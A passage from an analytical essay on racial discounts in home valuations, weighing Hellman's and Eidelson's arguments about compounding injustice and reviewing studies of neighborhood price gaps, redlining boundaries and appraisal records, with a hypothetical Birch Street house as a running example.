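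Hellman (2020), in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, distinguishes data that injustice has made inaccurate from accurate data that reflect injustice, much as others distinguish measurement bias from historical bias. In Hellman's example, a life insurer charges a victim of domestic abuse more because abuse victims are more likely to die during the policy. The prediction is accurate, but the victim, already physically harmed by the abuse, now also pays more for insurance because of it.

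In Hellman's terms, the insurer compounds the injustice. Someone compounds an injustice if she takes it, or its immediate effects, as her reason for acting, and her action makes the resulting harm worse or more lasting. Hellman argues that this is always a moral reason against the action, though other reasons can outweigh it.

She applies the principle to Darnell, a man who earns less than he should because employers have discriminated against him. He wants a mortgage, and his lender knows that relying on income would exclude many Black applicants, so it uses machine learning to find other predictors and settles on credit history, health and marital status. But discrimination may have damaged all three. Low pay, for instance, may have made it harder for him to keep up with bills. Even though the lender never considers his income or race, it still compounds the injustice if it rejects him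 on these grounds.

A low valuation on Birch Street has the same structure. Discrimination lowers the price, the lender relies on that price, and the owner can borrow less. Hellman's argument applies even though the model has no data on race and matches every sale price.

Hellman accepts that the lender has good reasons too, and suggests that her principle may change the decision only for applicants who fall slightly short. She does not require proof that injustice caused a disadvantage. She holds that people should act on the best evidence they have, and that the reason to disregard a disadvantage is weaker when injustice is less likely to have caused it. For example, a lender who suspects that floods explain most of the $45,000 gap has a weaker reason to disregard it than one who has ruled floods out.

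To cover the financial cost, Hellman suggests the insurer could charge all its customers a little more. A mortgage lender could do the same. If three of every 1,000 loans ended in the $33,450 loss above, a charge of about $100 per loan would cover the losses. But a competitor that didn't add the charge would be cheaper, so Hellman thinks a law binding every firm may be necessary.

*Indirect Discrimination and the Duty to Avoid Compounding Injustice* (Hellman, 2017) draws on a 1969 decision about a paper company whose seniority system kept Black workers out of better-paid jobs. The court held that a system that carries past discrimination forward is itself discrimination, except for effects that "safety and efficiency require". The collateral argument fits this exception only when the person using the valuation needs to know the resale price. A lender, for example, can say that safety requires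 lending no more than a home would sell for.

In *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction* (2021), Benjamin Eidelson, another legal scholar, doubts that compounding an injustice is a distinct wrong. He argues that people object to exploiting an injustice because doing so seems to express acceptance of it, and that this objection loses its force when a criterion would be just as useful if the injustice had never happened. He imagines a company that opens a shop wherever customers lack one, and happens to open near a rival that is struggling after a robbery. The company makes the rival's situation worse, but it doesn't exploit the robbery. Similarly, a lender would want to know a home's resale price even if there were no discrimination, and wants to know it whether race or flooding keeps the price low. Hellman replied that she still sees a wrong in such cases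 and that her intuitions and Eidelson's may differ. In *Using (Un)Fair Algorithms in an Unjust World*, Lippert-Rasmussen disagrees with her and argues that a decision-maker can compound an injustice without disrespecting the victim.

Home prices raise a further difficulty for Hellman. The duty she describes concerns how people treat victims of injustice, but the discount applies to a house no matter who owns it. An owner who bought on Birch Street last year paid only $255,000, so she loses nothing she paid for if the model values her house at $255,000. A white owner on the street gets the same low valuation as his Black neighbors. Hellman's principle best fits someone who has owned the house for decades while discrimination held back its price, but a valuation model doesn't distinguish between these owners.

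Eidelson's own objection to accurate predictions avoids this difficulty. He argues that racial inequality does special damage because it confirms stereotypes and concentrates disadvantage among people whose lives are closely connected. Decisions that preserve it are therefore troubling even if no one can trace it to a past wrong. This would give lenders a reason to care about low values in Black neighborhoods even if flooding caused them. But it also means that the case for a remedy depends on its results. Eidelson imagines a bank that relaxes its mortgage criteria to reach more Black borrowers, many of whom then default and end up worse off than if they hadn't borrowed. His argument would favor the bank's original criteria. Similarly, it would support lending against $300,000 on Birch Street only if most borrowers came out ahead.

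### Who gains and who loses from a low valuation

The harm from a low valuation is clearest when an owner refinances to take out cash, replacing her mortgage with a larger one. Suppose she owes $200,000 and can borrow up to 80 percent of her home's value. If the lender values the home at $300,000, she can borrow $240,000, repay the old loan, and keep $40,000. If the lender values it at $255,000, she can borrow only $204,000 and keep $4,000. A valuation 15 percent lower reduces her cash by 90 percent, because she still has to repay $200,000 and the full $36,000 reduction in the loan comes out of her cash.

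A low valuation restricts an owner more when she owes more. An owner with no mortgage could borrow $204,000 instead of $240,000, a reduction of only 15 percent. One who owes $210,000 couldn't refinance within the limit unless she paid in $6,000. The lost $36,000 of borrowing isn't itself a loss of wealth, since she would have to repay it with interest, but without it she may be unable to repair a roof or may have to use a more expensive kind of credit. An owner who only wants a lower interest rate from her existing bank may not need an appraisal, because the federal rule doesn't require one if the bank lends no new money beyond closing costs. The bank must still make some evaluation of the property.

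A low valuation also hurts someone who is selling. Say a buyer agrees to pay $275,000 for the Birch Street house. If the house is valued at $275,000, the lender would provide $220,000 and the buyer $55,000. If it is valued at $255,000, the lender would provide only $204,000, and the buyer would need $71,000. Unless the buyer can find the extra $16,000, the seller has to accept less or lose the sale. *Faulty Foundations*, from the community-lending coalition NCRC, describes both outcomes.

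The same valuation can help the buyer. He saves $20,000 if the seller lowers the price to $255,000, though he loses the house if she refuses. A valuation of $300,000 could harm him by persuading him to pay $45,000 more than he could resell the house for. If a Black buyer purchases from a white seller in a Black neighborhood, the discount can move money from a white household to a Black one, although he then faces the discount himself when he refinances or sells.

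Property tax reverses the refinancing result, so the market price is the fairer target. At a tax rate of 1.5 percent, the owner pays $3,825 a year on a value of $255,000 and $4,500 on a value of $300,000. If Cook County assessed homes at their discrimination-free value, it would tax owners in Black neighborhoods on value they couldn't get by selling. Even if the county lowered the rate to collect the same total, those owners would pay a larger share.

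The lender's defense fails for disaster aid. Howell reports that some programs use market value to decide how much aid a family can get after a disaster damages its home. But a new roof costs about the same on Ash Street as on Birch Street, and the government isn't planning to sell either house, so the resale price is only a proxy for what the family needs. Eidelson's reply to Hellman is also much weaker here, since market price would be a poor measure of repair costs even in a world without discrimination.

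### Compromises between the two targets

One compromise is to report both the market price and an estimate of the price without discrimination, so that a lender could use the market price while a regulator monitored the gap. But only the market price can be checked against sales. A single figure for the other price, such as $300,000, would look more precise than it is, so it would be more honest to report a range and state the assumptions behind it.

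Howell recommends that appraisers report a range based on all the comparable sales they use. The range would show how much those sale prices vary, but if every sale was on Birch Street, both ends would include the discount. She also recommends using comparable sales from similar areas with different racial makeups, and Howell and Korver-Glenn would have software choose them. If half of the sales came from each street in the example, their average would be $277,500. Mixing the sales reduces the discount, but the result is neither the likely resale price nor the discrimination-free value, so it doesn't give a lender or a regulator the figure they need.

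A more radical proposal is to stop basing values on sales. Howell and Korver-Glenn want a home's value to reflect the materials, labor and public resources used to build and maintain it. Howell has since worked on a "lifespan" method, in which local governments value the land by the communal resources that living there requires, and appraisers spread the cost of a roof or a floor over everyone who will benefit from it. These methods would remove buyers' prejudice from valuations, but also their ordinary preferences, such as what they would pay for a shorter commute. The resulting value differs from both the market price and the price without discrimination, and it may be far from what a lender could recover. Korver-Glenn acknowledged in an article for CNN (2022) that such alternatives are rare in home appraisal and that researchers seldom have the data to compare results.

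Lenders could instead keep the market valuation and change the terms of the loan. Eidelson cites work by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, who argue that a decision-maker who cares about outcomes for different groups should leave the prediction alone and change how she uses it, for example by setting a different threshold. On Birch Street, raising the loan limit from 80 to 94 percent of the $255,000 valuation would allow a loan of about $240,000. The owner could take out the same $40,000 as with the higher valuation, and her tax assessment wouldn't change.

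The loan would be just as risky as before, but everyone involved could see that the lender had advanced $36,000 more than its usual limit, and a public insurer could agree in advance to cover the excess. If the model had reported $300,000, the loan would appear in the lender's records as an ordinary 80 percent loan. Insurance would protect only the lender, though, and the owner would still owe more than she could net from a sale.

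Howell and Korver-Glenn propose lower interest rates for borrowers with less wealth and higher rates for wealthier ones. Cutting the rate on a 30-year loan of $204,000 from 6 percent to 5 percent would save the owner about $128 a month without increasing her debt. The lower rate would not give her the other $36,000, so it helps an owner who struggles with her payments more than one who needs a new roof now.

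## What sale price data show about racial discounts

The $45,000 discount on Birch Street is hypothetical. To find out how large real discounts are, researchers have compared prices across neighborhoods, followed individual houses from one sale to the next, and looked at houses on either side of old lending boundaries. These methods measure somewhat different things, so a small estimate from one doesn't necessarily contradict a large estimate from another.

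### Comparing similar homes in different neighborhoods

A widely discussed estimate comes from a 2018 study by Andre Perry, Jonathan Rothwell and David Harshbarger for the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington. They defined neighborhoods as census tracts, which typically have a few thousand residents. In *Biased appraisals and the devaluation of housing in Black neighborhoods*, a later Brookings defense of the study, Perry and Rothwell report that median home values were 55 percent lower in majority-Black tracts than in white ones. But homes in majority-Black tracts tend to be older and smaller, and local schools there tend to have lower test scores.

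The study therefore used a hedonic regression with 23 control variables. Eight describe the housing, such as the number of rooms and the year built. The other 15 describe the neighborhood, including commuting times, school test scores, walkability, the number of libraries and gas stations, and the share of households headed by single mothers. With these controls, homes in tracts where half the residents were Black were worth about 23 percent less than homes in tracts with few or no Black residents. That came to $48,000 per home, or $156 billion across all majority-Black neighborhoods.

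The study measured value by the median home value in a Census Bureau survey, which asks owners what they think their homes are worth, and by the median list price per square foot on the property website Zillow. Neither is a sale price, so the 23 percent figure applies to the prices that valuation models learn from only if sale prices carry a similar discount. Redfin, a real estate company, also used estimated values in its analysis of more than seven million homes. It found a $46,000 gap between comparable homes in primarily Black and primarily white neighborhoods, but no undervaluation in Pittsburgh, Houston or Fort Wayne.

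Perry (2019) told a congressional committee that the research aimed to measure the cost of racial bias, and that the answer would give policymakers "a target price for redress". But the 23 percent is the price gap that the controls don't explain, so it measures racial bias only if they capture everything else that buyers care about. In a later defense of the research, Perry and Rothwell wrote that they didn't know precisely what explained the gap, but considered racial discrimination the best explanation available.

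### The dispute over income and credit

Edward Pinto and Tobias Peter of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), another Washington think tank, reran the regression using the Brookings team's data and code. Peter (2022) presented their results to Congress in *Faulty Evidence and Misdiagnosed Solutions*. Pinto and Peter reproduced the gap almost exactly, then added two measures of residents' finances: the neighborhood's average credit score in 2013 and the share of home purchase loans made to one adult instead of two or more.

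| Controls added to the original 23 | Gap in list prices | Gap in Census home values |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.8% | 22.3% |
| Share of single borrowers | 14.6% | 13.7% |
| Credit score | 5.1% | 12.8% |
| Both | 1.9% | 7.6% |

With both controls, the gap in list prices was statistically indistinguishable from zero, but the gap in Census values was not. Pinto and Peter also tried a newer, more local credit score, which cut the list price gap to 0.3 percent. American Banker's *In debate over appraisal bias, rival researchers clash over key data* repeated that figure, but it is less reliable than the others. The scores date from November 2021, three years after Brookings published its study, and the confidence interval printed beside the estimate is for the older score, so the estimate's precision is unclear.

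Pinto and Peter then looked at 5,342 tracts where less than 1 percent of residents were Black. With the same 23 controls, homes in tracts with incomes at 75 percent of the area median were worth 35 percent less than homes in tracts at 200 percent. An average credit score of 675 rather than 750 was associated with a 51 percent gap in home values. Avoidance of Black neighbors could hardly explain these gaps, so the controls must miss something that differs between richer and poorer neighborhoods. For example, they don't measure nearness to water. In Jacksonville, Florida, where the Brookings method gave a 47 percent discount, about 80 percent of the tracts with almost no Black residents were at or near the water.

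This is good evidence that the 23 percent includes more than racial bias, but it doesn't show how much more. Perry and Rothwell replied that income could affect prices in white neighborhoods and race could still affect them elsewhere. They also questioned why residents' incomes should limit prices, since people from outside a neighborhood can buy homes there.

They also tested the criticism by adding median income and education to their model, which reduced the gap only from 23 to 22 percent. When they grouped neighborhoods by income and kept the richest and poorest, which Pinto and Peter had dropped, the gap was at least 14 percent in every group. They objected to the credit score because its formula is proprietary and might include race, although Peter cites a Federal Reserve report that found credit characteristics do not act as substitutes for race. They also objected that the share of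 single borrowers partly stands in for race, since 70 percent of approved Black applicants had no co-applicant, compared with 50 percent of approved white applicants.

Perry and Rothwell's most useful test compared Black neighborhoods with Hispanic neighborhoods, where residents have roughly similar incomes and education. In a model that estimated both discounts together, controlling for income and college education reduced the discount from 15 to 3 percent in Hispanic neighborhoods, but only from 28 to 23 percent in Black neighborhoods. If buyers cared only about class, the controls should have had a similar effect on both discounts. The neighborhoods may differ in other ways that the data omit, but low incomes alone explain this result poorly.

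Pinto and Peter also asked why Black buyers didn't take advantage of a 23 percent discount. In 2019, only 13 percent of Black borrowers earning more than 120 percent of the area median income bought in majority-Black neighborhoods. Pinto and Peter concluded that other neighborhoods must have better amenities. That is plausible, but discrimination could have helped produce the difference.

### What a control variable removes

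The economists Aislinn Bohren, Peter Hull and Alex Imas distinguish between direct and systemic discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating otherwise identical people differently because of their group. Systemic discrimination works through other characteristics, such as education, that already differ because of discrimination in the past or in another part of society. An employer who pays everyone with the same degree equally doesn't directly discriminate, but average pay will still differ between groups if colleges kept some of them out.

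Suppose buyers pay $45,000 less for a home on Birch Street than on Ash Street, $20,000 because the local school has lower test scores and $25,000 because the residents are Black. A regression that controls for test scores will estimate a racial discount of $25,000. That is the full effect of discrimination if the school's low scores have nothing to do with discrimination. But if discrimination lowered property values for decades, and the lost tax revenue caused the school's low scores, then discrimination accounts for the whole $45,000 and the estimate is $20,000 too low. The sale records and regression results are the same in both cases, so an analyst needs to know the school's history to interpret them.

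Controlling for residents' credit scores creates another problem because home prices can affect who lives in a neighborhood. Pinto and Peter explain their own results for white neighborhoods by noting that poorer households end up where homes are cheaper. Suppose discrimination is the only reason that homes on Birch Street cost $45,000 less. Families who can afford $255,000 but not $300,000 move in, and the average credit score falls. An analyst then compares Birch Street with a white street that has equally low credit scores, where homes are cheap because of a nearby highway. The prices match, so the regression shows no discount, even though discrimination lowered Birch Street prices by $45,000.

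Controlling for credit can therefore hide a real racial discount, but without that control, the effect of a waterfront view on price can be mistaken for racial bias. Peter acknowledges that Black residents' lower average income and wealth "certainly reflects a legacy of past racism and lingering racial bias", and argues from this that policy should address income and wealth instead of appraisals. For the same reason, his controls may remove some effects of discrimination along with the differences they are supposed to remove.

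Anyone estimating a discrimination-free value has to decide which of these effects to undo. Under a narrow definition, the value is what buyers would pay for the house, with its school and street as they are, if they and their lenders stopped discriminating. A broad definition also adjusts for how past discrimination changed the house and the school. The narrow definition suits a valuation model better because a model is supposed to value a house as it stands. But an analyst who uses it should not describe the result as the total cost of discrimination.

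### Following the same house from sale to sale

Researchers can avoid comparing different houses by looking at homes that sell more than once. Bayer, Casey and colleagues (2017), in *Racial and ethnic price differentials in the housing market*, did this with 2.1 million sales from 1990 to 2008 in Chicago, Los Angeles, San Francisco and the Maryland suburbs and cities around Baltimore and Washington. Mortgage records supplied the buyers' race and income.

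Suppose white buyers purchase two neighboring houses for $200,000 each in 1999. In 2006, one sells to another white buyer for $300,000 and the other to a Black buyer for $306,000. If the houses were equally well maintained, the Black buyer paid a 2 percent premium. Bayer and colleagues in effect averaged many such comparisons. They allowed for different price trends in each neighborhood and excluded houses whose records showed a major renovation.

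Black buyers paid 1.6 percent more than white buyers for the same house, and Hispanic buyers 1.7 percent more. The premiums rose to about 2 percent when Bayer and colleagues compared buyers with similar incomes and down payments. The basic estimate for Black buyers ranged from 1.1 percent in San Francisco to 2.9 percent in Chicago.

The result reversed in a simpler comparison that didn't follow individual houses. Among sales in the same neighborhood and period, Black buyers appeared to pay 1.5 percent less than white buyers, probably because white buyers tended to buy houses that were better in ways the records didn't show. A hedonic regression that compares whole neighborhoods has the same problem, and the unrecorded differences between houses may be much larger in that comparison.

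Sellers of every race charged Black and Hispanic buyers a similar premium, which makes sellers' prejudice an unlikely main cause. Bayer and colleagues suggest that some buyers may find it harder to search for homes or have less experience bargaining, but they couldn't determine the cause from their data. *Racial Housing Price Differentials and Neighborhood Segregation* (Box-Couillard and Christensen, 2024) found that these premiums were widespread in a much larger dataset of 40 million repeat sales. It also found that non-white buyers paid a premium when the seller was from another group, and that greater segregation caused larger premiums for Black buyers.

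Black buyers can pay a premium even when houses in Black neighborhoods sell at a discount. The premium is the extra amount a Black buyer pays for the same house, while the discount is a price difference between houses in different places. Suppose a white buyer would pay $255,000 for the Birch Street house and a Black buyer pays 2 percent more, or $260,100. She pays a $5,100 premium, but the price is still $39,900 below the discrimination-free value of $300,000. If she later sells to a white buyer for $255,000, she loses the premium.

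Segregation can raise the prices Black families pay and also lower home values in Black neighborhoods, because Black families compete for fewer homes and fewer white buyers bid in those neighborhoods. *Racial Segregation in Housing Markets and the Erosion of Black Wealth* (Akbar, Li and colleagues, 2019) found evidence of both effects in the period when many Black families moved to northern cities. The first Black families to buy on majority-white blocks paid 28 percent more, and the homes then lost 10 percent of their original value as the blocks became majority Black. A Black family would have paid $12,800 for a house worth $10,000 to a white buyer, and the house would later have been worth about $9,000.

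Comparing repeat sales of the same house can't measure the size of the discount on Birch Street. If discrimination lowers a house's price by 15 percent at every sale, the comparison removes that discount along with the effects of the house's other permanent features. Bayer and colleagues also adjust for neighborhood price trends, which removes any change in the discount that affects the whole neighborhood. The 2 percent premium they found for Black buyers still matters for models trained on sales, because it slightly offsets a neighborhood discount. If four in five buyers on Birch Street are Black, the premium raises the average recorded price there by about 1.6 percent.

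### Comparing houses across old redlining boundaries

A third approach is to look for places where discrimination changed sharply within a few blocks. On the Home Owners' Loan Corporation's maps from the 1930s, two houses a short walk apart could have different grades, such as C and D. Both would be near most of the same jobs and transport, so a price gap that opened after the maps appeared might be an effect of the maps.

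*The Effects of the 1930s HOLC “Redlining” Maps* (Aaronson, Hartley and Mazumder, 2021) applies this method to maps of 149 cities, using census data from 1910 to 2010 to compare homes within a quarter of a mile of each boundary. In 1930, before the maps existed, homes on the D side were already worth about 16 percentage points less than those on the C side. The gap grew to about 27 points in 1980, then shrank to 8 in 2000 and 2.6 in 2010.

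The areas already differed in 1930, so Aaronson and colleagues needed to estimate what would have happened without the maps. They drew imaginary boundaries by laying a grid over each city, and gave the most weight to those where race and housing had differed before the maps in the same way as at the real ones. By 1950 the gap in home values had essentially disappeared at these imaginary boundaries but persisted at the real ones. Aaronson and colleagues estimated that the maps could account for about 40 percent of the difference in home values between whole C and D neighborhoods from 1950 to 1980.

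They also found lasting gaps between B and C areas, which had almost no Black residents when the maps were made. In 2010, home values were still 7.5 points lower on the C side. This gap could be an effect of restricted credit, but it can't be a simple penalty for having Black residents in the 1930s. Using a similar method, Appel and Nickerson (2016) found in *Pockets of Poverty* that 1990 prices were 4.8 percent lower in redlined areas than in adjacent areas.

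In *The HOLC Maps*, Fishback, LaVoice and colleagues (2023) challenge the idea that the maps caused these gaps. They matched almost 300,000 addresses in nine large cities to the 1930 and 1940 censuses. In 1930, home prices were already 9 percent lower just on the D side of boundaries between C and D areas, and home values there fell further during the decade. Local real estate professionals, who advised the map-makers, seem to have recognized neighborhoods that were already in decline. If so, an imaginary boundary is a poor comparison even when the areas beside it looked similar in 1930, because the professionals may have had good reason not to draw a line there.

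Aaronson and colleagues give a partial answer. They separately examined the real boundaries that seemed least likely given the census data, such as lines drawn mainly to close off an area on the map. Home values and trends were similar on both sides of these boundaries before the maps, but gaps opened afterward. They also compared cities just above and just below 40,000 people, because the agency mapped only cities with at least that many. Home values fell in the cities just above the cutoff relative to those just below it, and no such difference appeared at other cutoffs, such as 25,000. This comparison doesn't depend on where boundaries were drawn, though it covers only small cities.

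It is less clear how the maps could have had such a large effect. *New Evidence on Redlining by Federal Housing Programs in the 1930s* (Fishback, Rose and colleagues, 2021) traced more than 16,000 loans in Baltimore, Peoria and Greensboro. The Home Owners' Loan Corporation had made about 90 percent of its loans before it started mapping, and lent to Black homeowners roughly in proportion to their numbers. But the Federal Housing Administration largely refused to insure mortgages in the low-income neighborhoods where most Black residents lived, and this pattern began before the maps existed and barely changed afterward. The gaps at the map boundaries may therefore partly reflect the Federal Housing Administration's own redlining.

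This dispute is mainly about the role of the maps, not whether discrimination affected housing. Fishback and colleagues estimate that bias in drawing the maps explains at most 4 to 20 percent of the concentration of Black households in D areas. They attribute most of the concentration to existing poverty and poor housing, which they say resulted from decades of discrimination. The 9 percent price gap in 1930 therefore raises the same problem as a school's test scores. Researchers have to subtract it to isolate the effect of the maps, but part of it may result from earlier discrimination.

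A boundary comparison also misses any discount that affects both sides. If buyers pay 15 percent less for every home around a boundary, homes on the two sides can have equal prices and still be undervalued. If prices differ across the boundary, some of the gap may reflect neglected repairs.

### A study of racial covenants

*The Long Shadow of Housing Discrimination* (Sood and Ehrman-Solberg, 2026) shows how discrimination can raise prices in white neighborhoods instead of lowering them in Black ones. The study covers racial covenants in Hennepin County, which includes Minneapolis. In 1948 the Supreme Court ruled that courts could no longer enforce these covenants. Developers often added them years before building any houses, so some neighborhoods planned with the same restrictions were built just before the ruling and others just after it.

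Sood and Ehrman-Solberg compared neighborhoods by the share of their covenanted homes built before the ruling. Where that share was about 34 percentage points higher, home values were 3.1 to 4.4 percent higher in the 2010s. These neighborhoods originally had larger houses, and the government later built interstate highways farther from them, so a hedonic regression that controlled for floor area and distance to a highway would remove part of the covenants' effect. The study compared only neighborhoods with covenants, in a single county, so it doesn't measure the gap between white and Black neighborhoods.

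### The range of discounts the evidence supports

Together, the studies support an average discount in majority-Black neighborhoods of about zero to 23 percent, though estimates from some versions of the Brookings model reach 29 percent. The lowest estimates control for residents' credit scores, and doing so could hide a real discount. The highest leave out credit scores and nearness to water, so they probably include some price differences unrelated to discrimination. The repeat-sales and boundary studies don't narrow this range, because their methods cancel out any discount that applies to all the homes they compare.

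The two think tanks' estimates are closest when they control for the share of single borrowers but not for credit scores. Pinto and Peter then get a gap of about 14 or 15 percent, and Brookings gets 13 to 16 percent in most versions. The 15 percent assumed for Birch Street is therefore a reasonable example, but not necessarily the best estimate, because the two teams used much of the same data and could easily share the same errors.

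For a house that sells for $255,000, the discrimination-free value would be $255,000 with no discount, $300,000 with a 15 percent discount and about $331,000 with a 23 percent discount. An auditor who tolerates a 5 percent shortfall would approve a model with equal sales ratios in the first case and reject it in the other two. The auditor also can't infer a particular neighborhood's discount from a national average, as the contrast between Jacksonville and Pittsburgh suggests. To apply any of these figures to Birch Street, an auditor would need local evidence on how its schools, houses and flood risk differ from those on Ash Street, and why.

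## What appraisal records show

Appraisal files contain details that neighborhood price studies lack, such as a home's condition and the comparable sales the appraiser chose. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac have required these files in a standard digital form since 2011. Their regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), publishes summary statistics and a 5 percent sample from the collection, called the Uniform Appraisal Dataset. The dataset holds about 45 million appraisals from 2015 to September 2023. Some are for loans that never went ahead, which are important to include because a low appraisal can make a loan fall through.

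Researchers can call an appraisal too low only by comparing it with another figure. They usually use the contract price for a purchase and an AVM's estimate for a refinancing. Either figure may include the same discount as the appraisal.

### Appraisals below the contract price

Freddie Mac (2021) compared 12 million purchase appraisals from 2015 to 2020 with the homes' contract prices. The appraisal was below the contract price for 7.4 percent of homes in majority-white census tracts (WHYY, *Black and Latino homeowners are about twice as likely as whites*) and 15.4 percent in mostly Latino tracts (The Real Deal, *Freddie Mac study of 12 million appraisals shows racial disparity*, 2021).

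These raw rates don't allow for other differences between the homes. Four FHFA researchers tried to account for these differences using 7.5 million purchase appraisals (Grodzicki, Cannon and colleagues, 2024, *Home Purchase Appraisals in Minority Neighborhoods*). Overall, 8.3 percent of the appraisals were below the contract price. The rate was 5.4 percentage points higher in a tract where half the residents were Black than in one with no Black residents. Controlling for the house, the comparable sales, the neighborhood, the local market and the individual appraiser reduced this gap to 1.9 points.

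Appraisers may also know about recent neighborhood changes that the data omit. Because such changes can't have affected the 1970 census, Grodzicki and colleagues used each tract's Black population share in 1970 to predict its share today, then tested whether the predicted share was related to low appraisals. This method gave a difference of 1.1 points. It assumes that the 1970 population affects today's appraisals only through today's population, which is doubtful if segregation left lasting problems that appraisers take more seriously than buyers do.

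The effect shrank by more than half when an appraiser had worked in the tract before, and by about two-thirds in tracts with many recent appraisals. An appraiser's general experience made little difference. Grodzicki and colleagues conclude that the cause is probably a lack of local information rather than a dislike of Black neighborhoods. But an appraiser who uses residents' race to fill gaps in her knowledge still treats homes differently because of race.

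*Mind the Appraisal Gap* (Jackson, 2024) also examines the buyer's race. Jackson, an economist at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, used about 10 million purchase appraisals from mid-2018 to 2020. In neighborhoods where most residents belonged to minority groups, minority buyers were nearly twice as likely as white buyers to get a low appraisal. In other neighborhoods, Black and Hispanic buyers were less likely to get one than white buyers of similar homes. General prejudice against Black and Hispanic buyers wouldn't explain both results.

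Jackson acknowledges that his comparison assumes the contract price is the home's "true value". If a buyer agrees to pay $255,000 for the Birch Street house and the appraiser values it at $245,000, the comparison shows a $10,000 shortfall, although the appraisal is $55,000 below the discrimination-free value. The comparison measures only what the appraiser takes off after buyers have applied their own discount.

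A contract price can also be too high. If Black and Hispanic buyers pay the premium that Bayer and colleagues found, even accurate appraisals would fall below their contract prices more often. This could explain part of Jackson's result in minority neighborhoods, but not the opposite pattern elsewhere. Pinto and Peter have suggested another explanation, that sellers' concessions inflate contract prices, but Jackson still found a gap after subtracting the concessions.

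The contract price could also hide bias, because appraisers almost always know it. In Grodzicki and colleagues' data, 29 percent of appraisals exactly matched the contract price and 63 percent were above it. An appraiser who thinks the Birch Street house is worth $245,000 may report $255,000 so the sale can go ahead. *Attribute misreporting and appraisal bias* presents evidence that some appraisers understate the features of a comparable home when they need a higher value. For example, recording the comparable as smaller than it is lets them add more to its price for the difference in size.

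### Adjusting old sales for rising prices

Appraisers rely on past sales, so they have to adjust for any change in prices since then. If a comparable home sold for $250,000 six months ago and local prices have risen 4 percent, its adjusted price is $260,000. An appraiser who skips this adjustment may value a similar house at $250,000 when a buyer has just agreed to pay $258,000. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac require the adjustment whenever the market has changed.

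*Underappraisal Disparities and Time Adjustments to Comparable Sales Prices in Mortgage Appraisals*, by FHFA researchers Doerner and Susin (2024), covers 987,797 purchase appraisals. For 89 percent of the homes, local prices had moved by more than 2 percent since at least one comparable sale, but appraisers made time adjustments for only 17 percent of all homes. They mostly did so when the appraised value would otherwise have been below the contract price. Of every 100 homes, 20 were valued below the contract price before any time adjustment. Appraisers made adjustments for 13 of those 20, and 10 of the 13 then reached the contract price. They made adjustments for only 4 of the other 80.

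Appraisers made time adjustments less often in Black neighborhoods. Susin's earlier FHFA paper, *Underappraisal Disparities and Time Adjustments* (2024), covers appraisals from mid-2018 to 2021. Among homes initially valued below the contract price, appraisers made time adjustments for 67 percent in majority-white tracts and 45 percent in majority-Black tracts. The adjustments brought 52 percent of these homes up to the contract price in majority-white tracts, but only 30 percent in majority-Black tracts. Yet appraisers had more reason to adjust in majority-Black tracts, because prices there were rising 14 percent a year, compared with 11 percent in majority-white tracts.

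In the larger study, final appraisals were below the contract price for 8.8 percent of homes in white tracts and 14.5 percent in Black tracts. After controlling for the house, the difficulty of the appraisal and the metropolitan area, Doerner and Susin estimated a gap of 3.6 percentage points. They then calculated how much of it came from time adjustments in two ways:

- They estimated the gap for homes whose comparable sales needed no adjustment. It was 1.7 points, so time adjustments would account for the other 53 percent.
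- They controlled for whether a home was below the contract price before any time adjustment. A gap of 2.4 points remained, which would mean that time adjustments account for 67 percent.

For Hispanic neighborhoods, the two methods gave 54 and 49 percent of a 3.9-point gap.

This evidence doesn't depend on knowing what a home would be worth without discrimination. If discrimination takes 15 percent off prices at both dates, a rise from $250,000 to $260,000 is still 4 percent, so the discount cancels out of the adjustment an appraiser should make. The contract price still affects which homes' initial values count as too low, and buyers in some neighborhoods may overbid more. But appraisers also left more homes in Black tracts below the contract price when Doerner and Susin compared homes with similar initial shortfalls. Doerner and Susin didn't establish why appraisers did this or try to determine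 whether it was intentional.

The Appraisal Institute's *Time Adjustment Research Contains Multiple Flaws* (2024) argues that Doerner and Susin's study misrepresents the appraisal process and demonizes the profession. In a passage reposted by the appraiser Mary Cummins, the institute also objects to the use of data from Zillow's valuation model, which it considers unreliable. Doerner and Susin used Zillow's ZIP code price indexes to calculate how large each adjustment should be, so errors in those indexes could affect their estimates. But the difference between 67 and 45 percent comes directly from what appraisers wrote on their forms.

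Pinto and Peter attribute racial gaps in appraisals to differences in income and credit, as they did with the Brookings estimates. When Doerner and Susin added neighborhood income, employment, age and homeownership, the gap in Black tracts fell from 3.6 to 2.9 points. They had no data on buyers' credit scores or whether they were first-time buyers, so overbidding by inexperienced buyers could account for some of the remaining gap.

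### Refinance appraisals compared with a model

In a refinancing, the appraiser usually meets the owner and has no contract price to aim for, so the owner's race could have more influence than in a purchase. *Appraising the Appraisal* (Williamson and Palim, 2022) compared 1.8 million refinance appraisals from 2019 and 2020 with estimates from two of Fannie Mae's automated valuation models.

| Owner and neighborhood | Median appraisal compared with Model 1 | Median appraisal compared with Model 2 |
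|---|---|---|
| Black owner, majority-white | 0.58% lower | 0.39% lower |
| Black owner, majority-Black | 0.25% lower | 0.63% lower |
| White owner, majority-white | 0.42% higher | 0.65% higher |
| White owner, majority-Black | 1.84% higher | 0.63% higher |

The differences were generally small, but they were larger among high appraisals. In majority-Black neighborhoods, appraisals were at least 10 percent above the first model's estimate for 23 percent of white owners and 13 percent of Black owners. Appraisals at least 10 percent below that estimate were about equally common for both groups.

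Williamson and Palim call the models "neutral benchmarks", which assumes the neutrality that is in question. Fannie Mae built them using its database of more than 54 million appraisals, so the models could reproduce any discount in those appraisals.

Comparing Black and white owners in the same neighborhood is more informative, because a neighborhood discount lowers the model's estimate for both. But the owners' homes may differ in ways the model can't detect. White owners in Black neighborhoods may be more likely to live on gentrifying blocks or to have renovated, and an appraiser would see the renovations. Williamson and Palim acknowledge that gentrification could explain the difference. Guo (2025) also stresses that unobserved housing quality matters in such racial comparisons.

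The word "overvalued" is also a problem. Fannie Mae's software records why it flags a high appraisal. For white owners in Black neighborhoods, the most common reason was that the appraiser used comparable sales from outside the immediate area. This accounted for 16.5 percent of their flagged appraisals, compared with 8.6 percent for Black owners.

Suppose a white owner on Birch Street gets an appraisal of $285,000 because the appraiser used some sales from Ash Street, and the model estimates $255,000. Williamson and Palim would count the appraisal as overvalued by 12 percent, but it is still $15,000 below the discrimination-free value. By the same comparison, a Black neighbor's appraisal of $255,000 would seem correct.

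### Correcting the model used as a benchmark

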